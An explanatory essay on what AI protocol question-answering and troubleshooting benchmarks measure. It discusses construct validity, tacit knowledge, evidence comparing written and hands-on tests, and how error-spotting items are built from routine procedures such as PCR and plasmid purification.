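# What protocol question-answering and troubleshooting benchmarks measure about laboratory skill

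## Protocol benchmarks and the claim their scores are used to support

Protocol benchmarks test AI models with questions about written laboratory procedures, mostly in biology. The model may have to find a mistake in the procedure, explain why an experiment failed, or work out what the scientist should change. AI companies, outside evaluators and makers of scientific software publish the scores, and readers often take them as evidence of practical laboratory ability. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends on what the questions measure.

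One made-up troubleshooting item involves a routine procedure, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA by taking a small tube through a repeating cycle of temperatures. At about 95 °C, the two DNA strands separate. The tube then cools so that primers, short pieces of DNA that mark where copying begins, can stick to the strands. At about 72 °C, an enzyme extends the primers into full copies. In the item, the model reads a protocol in which the tube cools only to 75 °C, although these primers come off their target at around 60 °C. A student followed the protocol and ran the product on a gel. The size markers looked normal, but the expected band of copied DNA was missing. The model has to identify the single change that would fix the experiment.

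A correct answer is to lower the temperature of the binding step to about 55 °C, because at 75 °C the primers hardly bind and the enzyme has nothing to extend. In a multiple-choice version, the model picks that change from a list that might also include more cycles or fresh loading dye. If the question is free-text, the model must propose the change itself, and a person or another model grades the answer against a key.

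### Protocols and why experiments fail

A protocol is a written step-by-step procedure for a laboratory experiment, including its reagents and instruments. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 27,000 protocols for *BioProBench* from six sources, including the journal Nature Protocols and the sharing site protocols.io. Some protocols contain mistakes. *LabCompiler* (2026), a framework for carrying out imperfect protocols, includes a test set of procedures that student teams wrote for the iGEM synthetic biology competition, with the teams' own errors left in. A second set contains planted faults, such as a missing step that should stop a labelling reaction before the cells are washed, or a procedure that prepares one number of samples and later calls for reagents for another.

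An experiment can fail even when its protocol contains no mistake. The student's binding temperature might have been right, and the gel blank because ethanol left over from purifying the DNA had inhibited the enzyme, or because the enzyme had sat too long on a warm bench. Neither cause would appear in the protocol. Authors leave out what they think is obvious, and part of what they know is tacit knowledge, which is practical knowledge that is hard to put into words or seldom written down. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives poor homogenization technique as an example of an execution error, where the instruction to break up the tissue is correct but the person does it badly.

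Scientists also change protocols to suit their own experiments. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a routine task, limited by the available reagents, access to instruments and earlier results. One change can spoil a later step. Doubling the volume of a PCR, for example, makes it warm and cool more slowly, so the old timings may no longer work.

Benchmark writers use both kinds of problem. In an error-spotting item, like the PCR question above, the model must find a mistake that someone deliberately put into the protocol. A troubleshooting item describes a failed or puzzling experiment, and the model must give the cause or the remedy. The two types overlap, since many error-spotting items also describe the failure that the planted mistake would cause.

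### Who runs the benchmarks

Some of these tests come from people who want AI to do more scientific work. In 2024, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for biology, released LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories, one of which, ProtocolQA, covers protocols. Its stated purpose was to measure whether models can perform research tasks, whereas most science tests had measured knowledge. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a harder suite that includes 125 new protocol questions, called ProtocolQA2. BenchBench-Protocol comes from Benchling, a company that makes software for laboratory scientists.

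AI companies also ask such questions because advice that rescues a student's experiment might help someone with little training make a biological weapon. They use the scores when deciding what safeguards a model needs. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the published evaluations of eight companies. Automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common included parts of LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Outside evaluators also run these question sets. In April 2026, SecureBio had a week to test two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filter on biological content switched off. SecureBio writes in its *GPT-5.6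 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that such testing helps developers understand and reduce the risks of their models.

FutureHouse wrote ProtocolQA to track progress towards automated research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes 108 of its questions, reworded for free-text answers, among the tests for biological and chemical danger. A high score on nearly the same questions is therefore evidence of progress for FutureHouse and of risk for OpenAI's safety staff.

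The table lists the main protocol benchmarks, including two not yet mentioned. Ivanov published BioLP-bench in 2024, and OpenAI introduced TroubleshootingBench with its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

| Benchmark | Year | Type of item | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 2024 | Error-spotting | Multiple choice; free text in OpenAI's version |
| BioLP-bench | 2024 | Error-spotting | Free text |
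| VCT | 2025 | Troubleshooting, often with an image | Multiple-response: the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one |
| BioProBench | 2025 | Error-spotting, supplying missing details, ordering steps, writing protocols | Multiple choice, true or false, ordering, free text |
| TroubleshootingBench | 2025 | Troubleshooting | Short free text |
| ProtocolQA2 | 2026 | Error-spotting | Free text |
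| BenchBench-Protocol | 2026 | Changing a protocol for a new purpose; about a fifth troubleshooting | Free text, with a rubric (a list of weighted grading criteria) |

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI tests in science into tests of knowledge, written procedure and executed work. It places most of the benchmarks in the table in the written procedure group. In these tests the model reads and writes text, and no one does any laboratory work.

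### Three claims from one score

If a model answers 80% of such questions correctly, readers might draw any of three conclusions. The knowledge claim is that the model knows how laboratory procedures work. The assistance claim is that it can help a person get an experiment to work. The direction claim, the strongest of the three, is that the model could direct laboratory work itself, choosing the next experiment and instructing technicians or robots.

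The blank gel illustrates the difference between these claims. If a model explains why primers cannot bind at 75 °C, its answer provides some support for the knowledge claim. For the model to help the student, the student must also mention the binding temperature, which a beginner may not think to do. The student must then trust the answer over the printed protocol and set up the new reaction without making another mistake. To direct the work, the model would have to detect the missing band without being asked about it, choose a control experiment that distinguishes a bad temperature from an inactive enzyme, and correctly determine when to order new primers.

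People who publish or use the scores make all three claims, sometimes without separating them. In its account of GPT-5.5, SecureBio makes only the modest claim that its fixed question sets measure expert-level knowledge. Anthropic's threshold for stricter safeguards involves an assistance claim, since Ho and Berg describe it as covering models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. The direction claim motivates BioProBench. Liu and colleagues argue that models' poor grasp of procedural logic holds back autonomous experimentation, and the lay summary of *BioProBench* for a 2026 machine-learning conference likewise describes accurate understanding of instructions as a requirement for automating experiments. That requirement is sensible, but a model could meet it in full and still be unable to run a laboratory.

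Descriptions of ProtocolQA can suggest more than the benchmark measures. OpenAI lists its free-text version under "wet lab capabilities", a wet lab being a laboratory where people handle liquids and living material, but describes it more narrowly as a measure of how well models answer open-ended questions about protocol troubleshooting. A news story, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025), went further. It drew on a press release that gave a ProtocolQA score of 0.83 against 0.79 for humans. The opening sentence described this as better-than-human "laboratory protocol comprehension", and the headline stated that the product "reportedly outperforms humans at lab protocol tasks". "Comprehension" is a fair description of what the score measures, but "tasks" will make most readers think of work at a bench.

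### Construct validity

Psychologists cannot observe traits such as anxiety or intelligence directly, so they infer them from answers to questions. A trait or ability that a test is meant to measure in this way is called a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces the idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Kearns argues that it matters for AI because users and policymakers care much more about whether a system can do mathematics than about its score on a particular mathematics benchmark. For protocol benchmarks, the construct most readers have in mind is bench skill, the ability to get an experiment to work in a physical laboratory.

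Validating ProtocolQA means validating a particular inference from its scores. Cronbach and Meehl thought it naive to ask whether a test is valid without specifying such an inference. Samuel Messick, who worked on educational testing, later defined validity as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on scores. Michael Kane turned this into a method in which researchers write out the whole chain of inferences from the score to the claim, then look for the weakest link.

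For the PCR question, the chain of inference might have four steps. First, the model's answer matches the key. Second, the model would do about as well on similar questions. Third, a model that does well on written questions also gives good advice about real failed reactions, where nobody has picked out the relevant facts beforehand. Fourth, a person who gets the advice can carry it out and see a band. The knowledge claim needs only the first two steps, and a decent benchmark can provide evidence for both. The assistance claim needs all four. The direction claim needs all four and more, because no one would be there to pose the question. The same questions can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

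Evidence for such links comes in several kinds, and face validity is the easiest to establish. A test has face validity when it appears to measure the right thing. The PCR item has it for a molecular biologist who reads it and remembers her own blank gel from last week. Face validity is useful because a test that working scientists found absurd would be hard to defend. But the item could look just as realistic to her if a model had answered it from a textbook table of temperatures.

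Content validity is how well the questions cover the important parts of the construct. BenchBench-Protocol has 32 tasks on protein biochemistry and purification and 27 on cell culture, but only two on live animals and fresh tissue and one on chemical synthesis. Its total score therefore reflects a fair range of protein work and almost no animal work. Difficulty also affects coverage. Sivakumar and colleagues chose hard tasks, and they warn that the scores may not reflect the routine adjustments that make up most of a laboratory's daily work.

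Other evidence comes from comparing tests with one another. If two groups each write their own questions about failed PCRs, models that do well on one set should do well on the other. This agreement is convergent evidence. The same scores should agree less with scores on an unrelated test, such as one on contract law, and that weaker agreement is discriminant evidence. Discriminant evidence is hard to get for language models because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns studied a large collection of benchmark results and found that the abilities standard statistical methods extract from them are often proxies for model size. Two protocol benchmarks could therefore rank models identically, and the ranking might still have little to do with laboratory skill.

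Criterion evidence shows that scores predict an outcome that matters in its own right, here success in a physical laboratory. Usage varies, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) calls the prediction of later performance predictive validity. To collect such evidence for PCR, one could give a hundred students a failing reaction, let each group consult a model with a different score, and count how many in each group get a band of the right size. *BioPlanner* (2023) took an early step in this direction by reporting that a protocol written by a model ran successfully in its authors' own laboratory. One success shows that a model can write a working protocol, but not that models with higher scores on protocol questions are better at it, which is what readers of the scores need to know.

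Criterion evidence is also slow and expensive to collect, which is why people fall back on question sets. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* concedes that studies of whether access to AI makes people more successful at biological tasks would be the strongest evidence about misuse, but defends benchmarks as weaker evidence that is still useful. In papers on newer benchmarks, Sivakumar and colleagues state that theirs does not directly measure whether models improve experimental outcomes at the bench, and Laurent and colleagues list wet-lab execution among the parts of real research that LABBench2 simplifies.

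### How often benchmark makers offer such evidence

Protocol benchmarks belong to a field that often publishes benchmarks without evidence of their validity. Bean and colleagues used keywords and automatic screening to narrow down more than 46,000 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, then had 29 expert reviewers read the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Only 53.4% of these papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did, and even an argument that the design better captured users' intentions could count as evidence. Of the 445 papers, 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others of its kind, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

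Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query for a request in plain English, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Such tests matter for the scores in the press release behind Buntz's headline, 0.83 against 0.79. If the run used about a hundred questions, as OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA does, the difference is about four questions, which chance alone could easily produce.

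For the 46 papers in the review that two reviewers coded, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are less precise than their decimal places imply. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out benchmarks from company laboratories and specialist journals. TroubleshootingBench first appeared in a company's model card and BioLP-bench as a biology preprint. The review is a fair guide to AI benchmarks in general, but each protocol benchmark still needs to be checked on its own evidence.

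## What bench skill consists of and which parts a written test can reach

Passaging cells, a weekly chore in many biology laboratories, calls for most of the skills used at the bench. Many animal cells grow stuck to the bottom of a plastic flask, under a layer of nutrient liquid called medium. Once they cover most of the bottom, a scientist moves some of them to a new flask. She removes the old medium, rinses the cells with a salt solution and adds trypsin, an enzyme that cuts the proteins holding the cells down. After a few minutes, the cells come loose. She then adds fresh medium containing serum, which stops the enzyme, and transfers a share of the cells.

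The protocol for this fits on half a page, but carrying it out week after week takes at least six abilities. A written test can measure some of them much better than others.

| Part of bench skill | Example from passaging cells | What can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing why each step is there | The rinse removes old serum, which would block the trypsin | Text |
| Planning time and reagents | Transferring the right share of cells, so that the new flask fills up on Thursday and not on Sunday | Text, for the most part |
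| Diagnosing failure | Working out why the cells are still stuck after ten minutes | Text, if someone supplies the relevant facts |
| Reading visual signs | Seeing that the cells have rounded up and are about to come loose | An image for recognising the sign; physical work for finding it |
| Handling materials | Drawing the liquid up and down firmly enough to break up clumps without damaging the cells | Physical work only |
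| Noticing that something is wrong | Seeing on Monday morning that the medium is slightly cloudy, a possible sign of bacteria | Text or images in part; physical work for the rest |

Gatsby's *Practical skills of new undergraduates* describes workshops in 2011 at which 45 staff from British bioscience, chemistry and physics departments discussed what new students need. They took practical skills to mean whatever effective practical work requires, a broader meaning than the common one of handling alone.

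Written tests are well suited to testing whether someone can give reasons and make plans, because most of that ability is being able to put the answer in words. For example, if cells double once a day and a scientist wants a full flask in three days, she should transfer about an eighth of them. A benchmark can include this calculation as a question, and a grader can check the number.

Much of the work of diagnosing a failed experiment is gathering facts. When cells will not detach from a flask, for example, a scientist might try a fresh tube of trypsin on a spare flask. If a written question mentions that the old tube spent a week at room temperature, the model doesn't have to gather that evidence itself. A benchmark could test more of the skill by withholding such facts until the model asks for them.

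Descriptions of visual signs cause a similar problem. A test-taker who reads that the cells are "round and drifting" doesn't have to recognize this by eye. A photograph tests some of that skill, but someone else has already focused the microscope and chosen a typical patch of the flask.

Noticing a problem is harder still to test, because a question about what went wrong already implies that something did. Benchmark writers could mix in records from uneventful days and ask only what to do next. They would also have to count false alarms, since a student who suspects bacteria every morning will throw away many healthy cells. Even then, a written record includes signs such as cloudy medium only if somebody has already noticed them.

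A written test can measure knowledge about handling, but not handling itself. For example, the plunger of an ordinary laboratory pipette has two stops. The user presses to the first stop, dips the tip, releases the plunger slowly to draw up liquid, and later presses through to the second stop to empty the tip. A beginner who presses to the second stop before dipping will draw up too much. A multiple-choice question can test whether a model knows this, but not whether anyone can repeat the motion consistently two hundred times in an afternoon.

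### Tacit knowledge, before and after someone writes it down

Handling and noticing depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed up the idea in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face at once, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to find that friend in a crowd.

The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, based on why people don't put it into words. People could explain relational tacit knowledge, but they keep it secret or assume that everyone already has it. Everyone in a laboratory may know that the left-hand incubator runs warm, for example, without anyone having written it down. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. A physicist can write down the equations for staying upright, but riders can't use them to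 balance. People acquire collective tacit knowledge only by living among others who share it. A new student learns from her colleagues, for example, how faint a band on a gel can be before they stop trusting it.

Relational knowledge, such as the warm incubator example, stops being tacit once someone describes it, as an expert does when writing a benchmark item and its answer key. So when people say that the VCT tests tacit knowledge, "tacit" can only mean that the knowledge was seldom written down before the questions existed.

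Bench tricks that a beginner cannot look up are still worth testing. A model that gets them right has either worked them out or pieced them together from scattered remarks. But the tricks stay hard to look up only for a while. If the questions leak, or if scientists start to discuss the same tricks online, the benchmark becomes an ordinary test of published knowledge even though its questions haven't changed.

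Somatic knowledge, by contrast, stays tacit even when an expert describes it in writing. An expert can write that thick liquids such as glycerol need a slow release of the plunger, and an item can ask about this, but it can't test whether someone has the thumb control to do it. With collective knowledge, an item can capture a single judgement, such as that most experts would repeat a particular gel, but not the continual contact with colleagues that keeps such judgements in line with theirs.

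### Knowing how and knowing that

In the 1940s, Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction between knowing facts and knowing how to do things, and philosophers have argued over it since. On his view, a person could learn any number of facts, such as that serum blocks trypsin, and still not know how to passage cells.

Ryle's main argument is a regress. One version, the "contemplation argument" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, starts from the assumption that a person must consider a fact about how to do something before she can do it intelligently. But considering a fact can also be done well or badly, so to do it intelligently she would first have to consider another fact, about how to consider facts, and so on without end. She would never pick up the flask. Ryle concluded that knowing how cannot be defined in terms of knowing that.

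Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that there is no fundamental distinction between knowing how and knowing that (summarised in Navarro, 2019). For them, knowing how to passage cells means knowing that some particular way of doing it is a way for you to do it. They add that you must grasp that way practically, because a student who watches a demonstration can truthfully think "that is how to do it" and still ruin the cells. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, calls the account highly contested, and philosophers on both sides have since proposed alternatives.

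Correct written answers about pipetting don't establish that a person can pipette, whichever side of this dispute is right. On Ryle's view, they show that she knows facts and leave open whether she has the know-how. Stanley and Williamson hold that know-how is knowledge of a fact, but the person must grasp that fact in a practical way, and a written answer doesn't reveal whether she does.

Written tests are better suited to measuring diagnosis. People can reason well or badly, a point the regress argument relies on, so a model that consistently finds the causes of unfamiliar failures from written descriptions shows know-how in diagnosing from descriptions. Readers of its score still have to ask how much laboratory diagnosis starts from a description that someone else has prepared.

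### Whether handling is the main obstacle

Some sceptics think that untrained people can't do difficult biology mainly because they lack somatic tacit knowledge. If so, even high scores on written tests are weak evidence of danger. Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, take this objection seriously and point out that multiple-choice tests generally leave out knowledge gained by doing. They include in this criticism an unpublished OpenAI test titled "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". Many studies in which people work with a model's help have the same gap, because the participants produce written plans. Ho and Berg's examples include Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 and Meta's for Llama 3.

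Even so, Ho and Berg doubt that handling is the main obstacle. Expert virologists list it among several difficulties and do not appear to rank it far above the others. Ho and Berg also argue that high scores should somewhat sway anyone who worries about tacit knowledge in general, since much of that knowledge is not somatic. They conclude that settling the matter would probably take expensive physical tests.

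The second argument is sound and follows from Collins's division, since a model may well supply the tricks that practitioners leave unsaid even if it cannot supply manual skill. The evidence from virologists is weaker. Ho and Berg rely on what experts emphasise in discussions of synthetic virology, and experts are poorly placed to judge how hard their own handling is to learn, because someone who has pipetted for twenty years hardly thinks about it. Sceptics who consider handling most important have not measured its importance either.

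### What happens when people take both kinds of test

Long before anyone tested a language model, teachers and examiners wanted to know whether written tests could replace hands-on examinations, which are slow and costly.

Medical schools often start from a scheme that George Miller published in 1990. *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019) describes its four levels, from bottom to top, as knowledge ("knows"), the application of knowledge ("knows how"), skill in a simulated setting ("shows how") and performance with real patients ("does"). Written questions suit the two lower levels, and examiners assess the upper two by watching. Miller's "knows how" differs from Ryle's because it covers applied knowledge that a written case can test. Protocol benchmarks belong on the two lower levels, and a good troubleshooting item reaches the second.

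School science in England makes a similar division. UK government rules require teachers to watch students carry out at least 12 practical assignments during an A level science course. The written papers must also give at least 15% of their marks to questions that assess practical skill "indirectly". To find out whether a reform of these courses had changed students' skills, the exam regulator had assessors watch about 1,750 new undergraduates do five or six hands-on tasks, rather than relying on written marks (Ofqual, *Assessing science practical skills at A level*, 2018).

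#### Paper towels, bugs and mystery boxes

The most direct comparison is in *Performance Assessment in Science* (Shavelson, Baxter and Pine, 1991), a California study that used three investigations designed for fifth and sixth graders, aged about ten to twelve. In Paper Towels, the child worked out which of three towels held the most water. In Electric Mysteries, the child connected batteries, bulbs and wires to six closed boxes to find out what each contained. In Bugs, the child tested whether sow bugs (small woodlice) prefer light or dark and damp or dry places. Trained observers scored the procedure as well as the conclusion.

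The researchers then made cheaper substitutes. Children kept notebooks of their hands-on work, detailed enough for a friend to repeat it. Two of the investigations also had a computer version, in which a simulated bulb glowed as brightly as a real one would. The paper versions used short-answer and multiple-choice questions, with wrong options based on mistakes the researchers had seen children make. A child who connects the wrong wire sees that the bulb stays dark and can try again, but on paper nothing happens. The researchers considered this difference fundamental.

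*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) later compared four methods for 186 of the children. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the children identically, and 0 means that one ranking gives no guide to the other. The average correlation between pairs of methods was 0.42. Observers' scores agreed well with notebook scores, at 0.84 for Electric Mysteries and 0.71 for Bugs, but both agreed much less with the simulations and the short answers. *What We've Learned About Assessing Hands-On Science* (Shavelson and Baxter, 1992) reported a similar average correlation, about 0.45, between traditional multiple-choice science tests and hands-on work.

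Protocol benchmarks resemble the short-answer questions, which ask about an experiment that the person answering has not done. A notebook that a friend could follow is more or less a protocol, but each child wrote hers after doing the experiment, so the notebooks' success may not carry over to the benchmarks.

Later work showed that the children's performance was unstable. When 26 of them repeated two of the tasks after five months, the largest share of the variation, 59%, came from particular children doing better on particular tasks on particular days. Two measurements that vary this much cannot agree closely, even if they measure the same ability. Shavelson and two colleagues therefore reanalysed the data in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999) and withdrew the conclusion that simulations were worse substitutes than notebooks. They found that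 observation, notebooks and simulations were about equally exchangeable, and that the children's inconsistency limited all three.

Rosenquist, Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo (2000), in *On the “Exchangeability” of Hands-On and Computer-Simulated Science Performance Assessments*, examined why children's hands-on and simulation scores differ. A child's hands-on scores agreed no better with her own hands-on scores from another day than with her simulation scores, as they should have if the two methods measured different abilities. That left partial knowledge as the likely cause, either alone or in combination with the method. A child who half understands circuits gets them right on some days and wrong on others.

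That supports the simulations more than the paper questions. *The interchangeability of assessment methods in science* (Sugrue, Webb and Schlackman, 1998) compared hands-on tests with written versions of the same tasks and found that they were not interchangeable, even after correcting for unreliability. A simulation responds to what the child does, and this may be the difference that matters.

#### Doctors and medical students

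Studies in medicine have larger samples, and patients are arguably more like cell cultures than paper towels are. In the usual practical examination, students move between timed stations and examine an actor or a dummy while an assessor fills in a checklist. *Comparability of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs) and Written Tests* (Chang, Holbrook and colleagues, 2023) gathered 40 correlations between total scores on these examinations and on written ones, and 31 were below 0.40. *Preparedness and performance in pediatric assessment* (Lemoine, Sabourdin and colleagues, 2026), a recent French study, found similarly low correlations of 0.29 and 0.21 in classes of 345 and 492 students. Of the students in the top third on the written test, 45% were also in the top third on the practical one, compared with about a third expected by chance.

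The French practical exam consisted of only two eight-minute stations, too short to measure practical skill well, so it is weak evidence that written tests miss most of that skill. A written test is unlikely to predict a practical exam better than a second practical exam does. In *Factors predicting students’ performance in the final pediatrics OSCE*, two practical exams correlated at 0.51 with each other, and the final practical correlated nearly as strongly with two written exams, at 0.45 and 0.47.

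Statisticians can estimate how strongly two tests would correlate if both were perfectly reliable by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Jansen, Tan and colleagues (1995), in *Assessment of competence in technical clinical skills of general practitioners*, did this for 49 family doctors and 47 trainees. The doctors spent two hours at eight stations, doing tasks such as resuscitating a dummy or examining a sprained ankle. They also judged 125 written statements true or false, such as whether a given rate of chest compressions was right for an infant. The observed correlation was 0.29 for the full written test and 0.33 for the statements that matched the content of the stations. The corrected correlation was 0.54 for the full written test. For the matching statements, each test had a reliability of 0.43, so the corrected correlation was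 0.33 divided by 0.43, or 0.77.

A correlation of 0.77 is substantial, though such large corrections magnify any error in the reliability estimates. The gap between 0.54 and 0.77 suggests that written questions predict performance best when they cover the same procedures that people later perform. A benchmark that mostly covers protein purification may therefore predict cell culture skill poorly, even when people take it.

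Written exams sometimes also predict performance years later. Chang and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which low scores on the written part of the national licensing exam predicted poor ratings in later peer reviews of quality of care. Adding the practical part did not significantly improve the prediction.

A hands-on test also misses some of what a written test captures. An assessor who hears the right diagnosis does not learn how the student reached it. Witheridge and colleagues describe a study of 65 medical students whose practical scores did not correlate with their diagnostic reasoning. Similarly, a student in the laboratory can get a perfect flask of cells by copying her neighbour, without knowing what the rinse is for.

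Shavelson and colleagues estimated that their science study would have needed about 23 tasks to rank people reliably, and a more tightly scripted Californian assessment about eight. Jansen and colleagues would have needed ten hours of stations instead of two. So a laboratory experiment to validate a protocol benchmark can easily miss a real link between advice and success if it uses only one procedure, done once.

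### Why the human results may not carry over to models

Even if the high estimates are right and written scores predict practical skill fairly well in people, the same scores might not predict it in models, because people learn the two together. A biology student learns why serum blocks trypsin in the same months, and often in the same room, as she learns to hold a flask. Diligence and good teaching improve both. Her written mark therefore gives an examiner some evidence of her practical skill, even though no question tested it.

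Performance on written and practical exams can be closely related, as it was among British medical students. *The Academic Backbone* includes an analysis of their marks from five years of written exams and five years of practical ones. One factor accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in all ten marks. There were hints of a second factor, which separated the early science years from the later clinical years rather than written exams from practical ones.

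A student's written mark can indicate how well she handles lab equipment because students usually practise at the bench while they study. A language model learns from text, images and automated feedback, without any bench practice, so its score is not the same evidence of handling skill. Similarly, high marks on a driving theory test may well go with better driving, because most candidates are taking lessons at the time, but a high mark would not show that someone who had memorised the handbook and never driven could drive.

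Some people have learned about a field without practising it. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans distinguish "contributory" expertise, which lets a person do the work of a field, from "interactional" expertise, which lets her talk about it fluently with those who do. Collins is himself an example. After years among physicists who study gravitational waves, he answered written questions well enough that specialists could not reliably tell him from one of their own, yet he could not have run their detectors. Shavelson and Baxter also found that hands-on tests distinguished children who had done hands-on science from children who had learned from a textbook. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the textbook was about health and the children who used it had learned very little science of any kind.

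This argument has limits, because models learn from text written by people with bench experience, including methods sections, troubleshooting guides and forum complaints about cells that will not detach. Models can pick up a good deal of relational tacit knowledge from these sources. The broken link between written answers and bench skill matters most for handling and noticing, and least for reasons and plans, which the questions test directly.

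When a model matches human experts' average score on a set of protocol questions, it has matched them only on those questions. The experts who took the test can also passage cells in the laboratory, but an equal score does not imply that the model can.

### What an adviser needs

These limits matter less for the claim that a model can assist someone in the lab, because an adviser does not have to do the physical work. Many senior scientists have not used a pipette in years, and their students still go to them when an experiment fails. A model in that role needs only the part of bench skill that can be put into words, and a written test measures that part.

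The reply works well for reasons, plans, and tricks that could be written down but haven't been. It also applies partly to handling, because written advice can give a beginner an exercise for steadying her thumb. A model might tell her to pipette 100 microlitres of water onto a balance ten times and compare each weight with the expected 100 milligrams. If the readings scatter, she needs practice. If they are all too high, she is probably pressing to the second stop before dipping the tip. She still has to acquire the skill herself, but the advice tells her what to practise and how to know when she has learned it.

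The comparison with a senior scientist works less well for noticing. She can rely on students who have learned what to report, and she can walk over and look at the flask. A model advising a beginner has neither advantage, and the beginner, like the student with the blank gel, may leave out the fact that matters. The model can request missing details if it can identify which ones to request, but most written items do not measure this.

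The reply also leaves open the last step of the assistance claim, in which the student acts on the advice. Only an experiment can show how much good advice helps someone without hands-on training, and researchers have tested this with novices in an eight-week laboratory trial.

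## Error-spotting questions made by altering published protocols

The error-spotting items in ProtocolQA, BioLP-bench, BioProBench and ProtocolQA2 start from working protocols. Adding an error to a protocol is an easy way to write a question, because whoever made the change already knows the answer. But a model can find the error in several ways, and some require no understanding of the experiment.

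The question writer starts with a protocol that people have used successfully and changes or removes an important detail, such as a temperature or a washing step. For ProtocolQA and ProtocolQA2, the writer also describes the bad result that the change would cause. The model then has to identify what went wrong, and the correct answer comes from the original protocol.

### A plasmid item from start to finish

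Plasmids are small circles of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their main chromosome. Laboratories purify them routinely, often with a protocol like this one, shortened here:

1. Spin 5 ml of an overnight culture of harmless laboratory bacteria, pour off the liquid and resuspend the cells in 250 microlitres of buffer.
2. Add 250 microlitres of an alkaline detergent solution, mix gently and wait no more than 5 minutes.
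3. Add 350 microlitres of an acidic salt solution, mix, and spin for 10 minutes.
4. Pass the clear liquid through a small column with a membrane that binds DNA.
5. Wash the column with a solution containing ethanol, then spin it empty for 1 minute to dry it.
6. Add 50 microlitres of water, wait 1 minute, and spin to collect the plasmid.

The alkaline solution in step 2 bursts the cells and separates the two strands of their DNA. A plasmid's strands are closed circles, linked like two rings of a chain, so they stay together and pair up again when step 3 neutralises the alkali. The much longer chromosome cannot pair up properly, so it clumps with the protein and the spin removes it. But if the plasmid sits in alkali too long, its strands collapse into a tangle that never pairs correctly again.

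To make the item, the writer changes "no more than 5 minutes" to "50 minutes" and adds this result: a student who followed the protocol got plenty of DNA, but a restriction enzyme, which cuts DNA at a particular sequence, failed to cut most of it. On a gel, much of the DNA ran ahead of the normal plasmid band. The model has to name the single change that would fix the preparation. The correct answer is to shorten the wait in step 2 to 5 minutes.

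A model could reach the answer by causal reasoning. The uncut DNA and the fast-running band suggest a tangled plasmid, and step 2 is where tangling happens. The model could also recall this particular document or the five-minute limit that appears in many similar protocols. Or it could notice that only one wait in the protocol lasts more than 10 minutes. If the item is multiple choice, the model could instead rule out options such as "Start with more bacteria", which cannot be right because the student already has plenty of DNA.

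All four routes earn the same mark, but some would help a student more than others. Suppose her protocol correctly says 5 minutes, but she took a phone call during step 2 and came back after 50 minutes. Reasoning from the symptoms can lead to the question of how long the tube stood in alkali, but comparing the text with a remembered version or scanning it for odd numbers will reveal nothing wrong.

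### How the four benchmarks build their items

| Benchmark | Source protocols | The planted error | The model's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Public | An added error or a missing detail | Pick the fix for a described bad result |
| BioLP-bench | Common procedures from 11 techniques | One that would ruin the experiment, among harmless changes | Name the mistake that matters |
| BioProBench (error correction) | Nearly 27,000 collected protocols | A subtle change made by a language model; half the items have none | Judge whether the text is correct |
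| ProtocolQA2 | Public, plus some unpublished | One that an expert introduces | Name one error that explains a described bad result |

In BioLP-bench, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, the test-taker must find the mistake that would make the experiment fail and ignore changes that would not affect the outcome. This is a useful safeguard against memorization. In the plasmid protocol, the writer might also lengthen the 10-minute spin to 12 minutes, which does no harm. A model that remembers the original would then find two differences and still have to work out which one matters. The task is hard for open models, and the best of the four in the report, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 25%.

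BioProBench is large because a language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote its questions. Liu and colleagues had it make small changes to reagents, parameters and operations in published protocols, and produce an equal number of correct counterparts. Automatic filters removed badly formed items, and biologists with PhDs reviewed a random 10% of the rest. No biologist checked most of the planted errors, so some may be harmless, like the 12-minute spin. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on language models may have introduced subtle inaccuracies.

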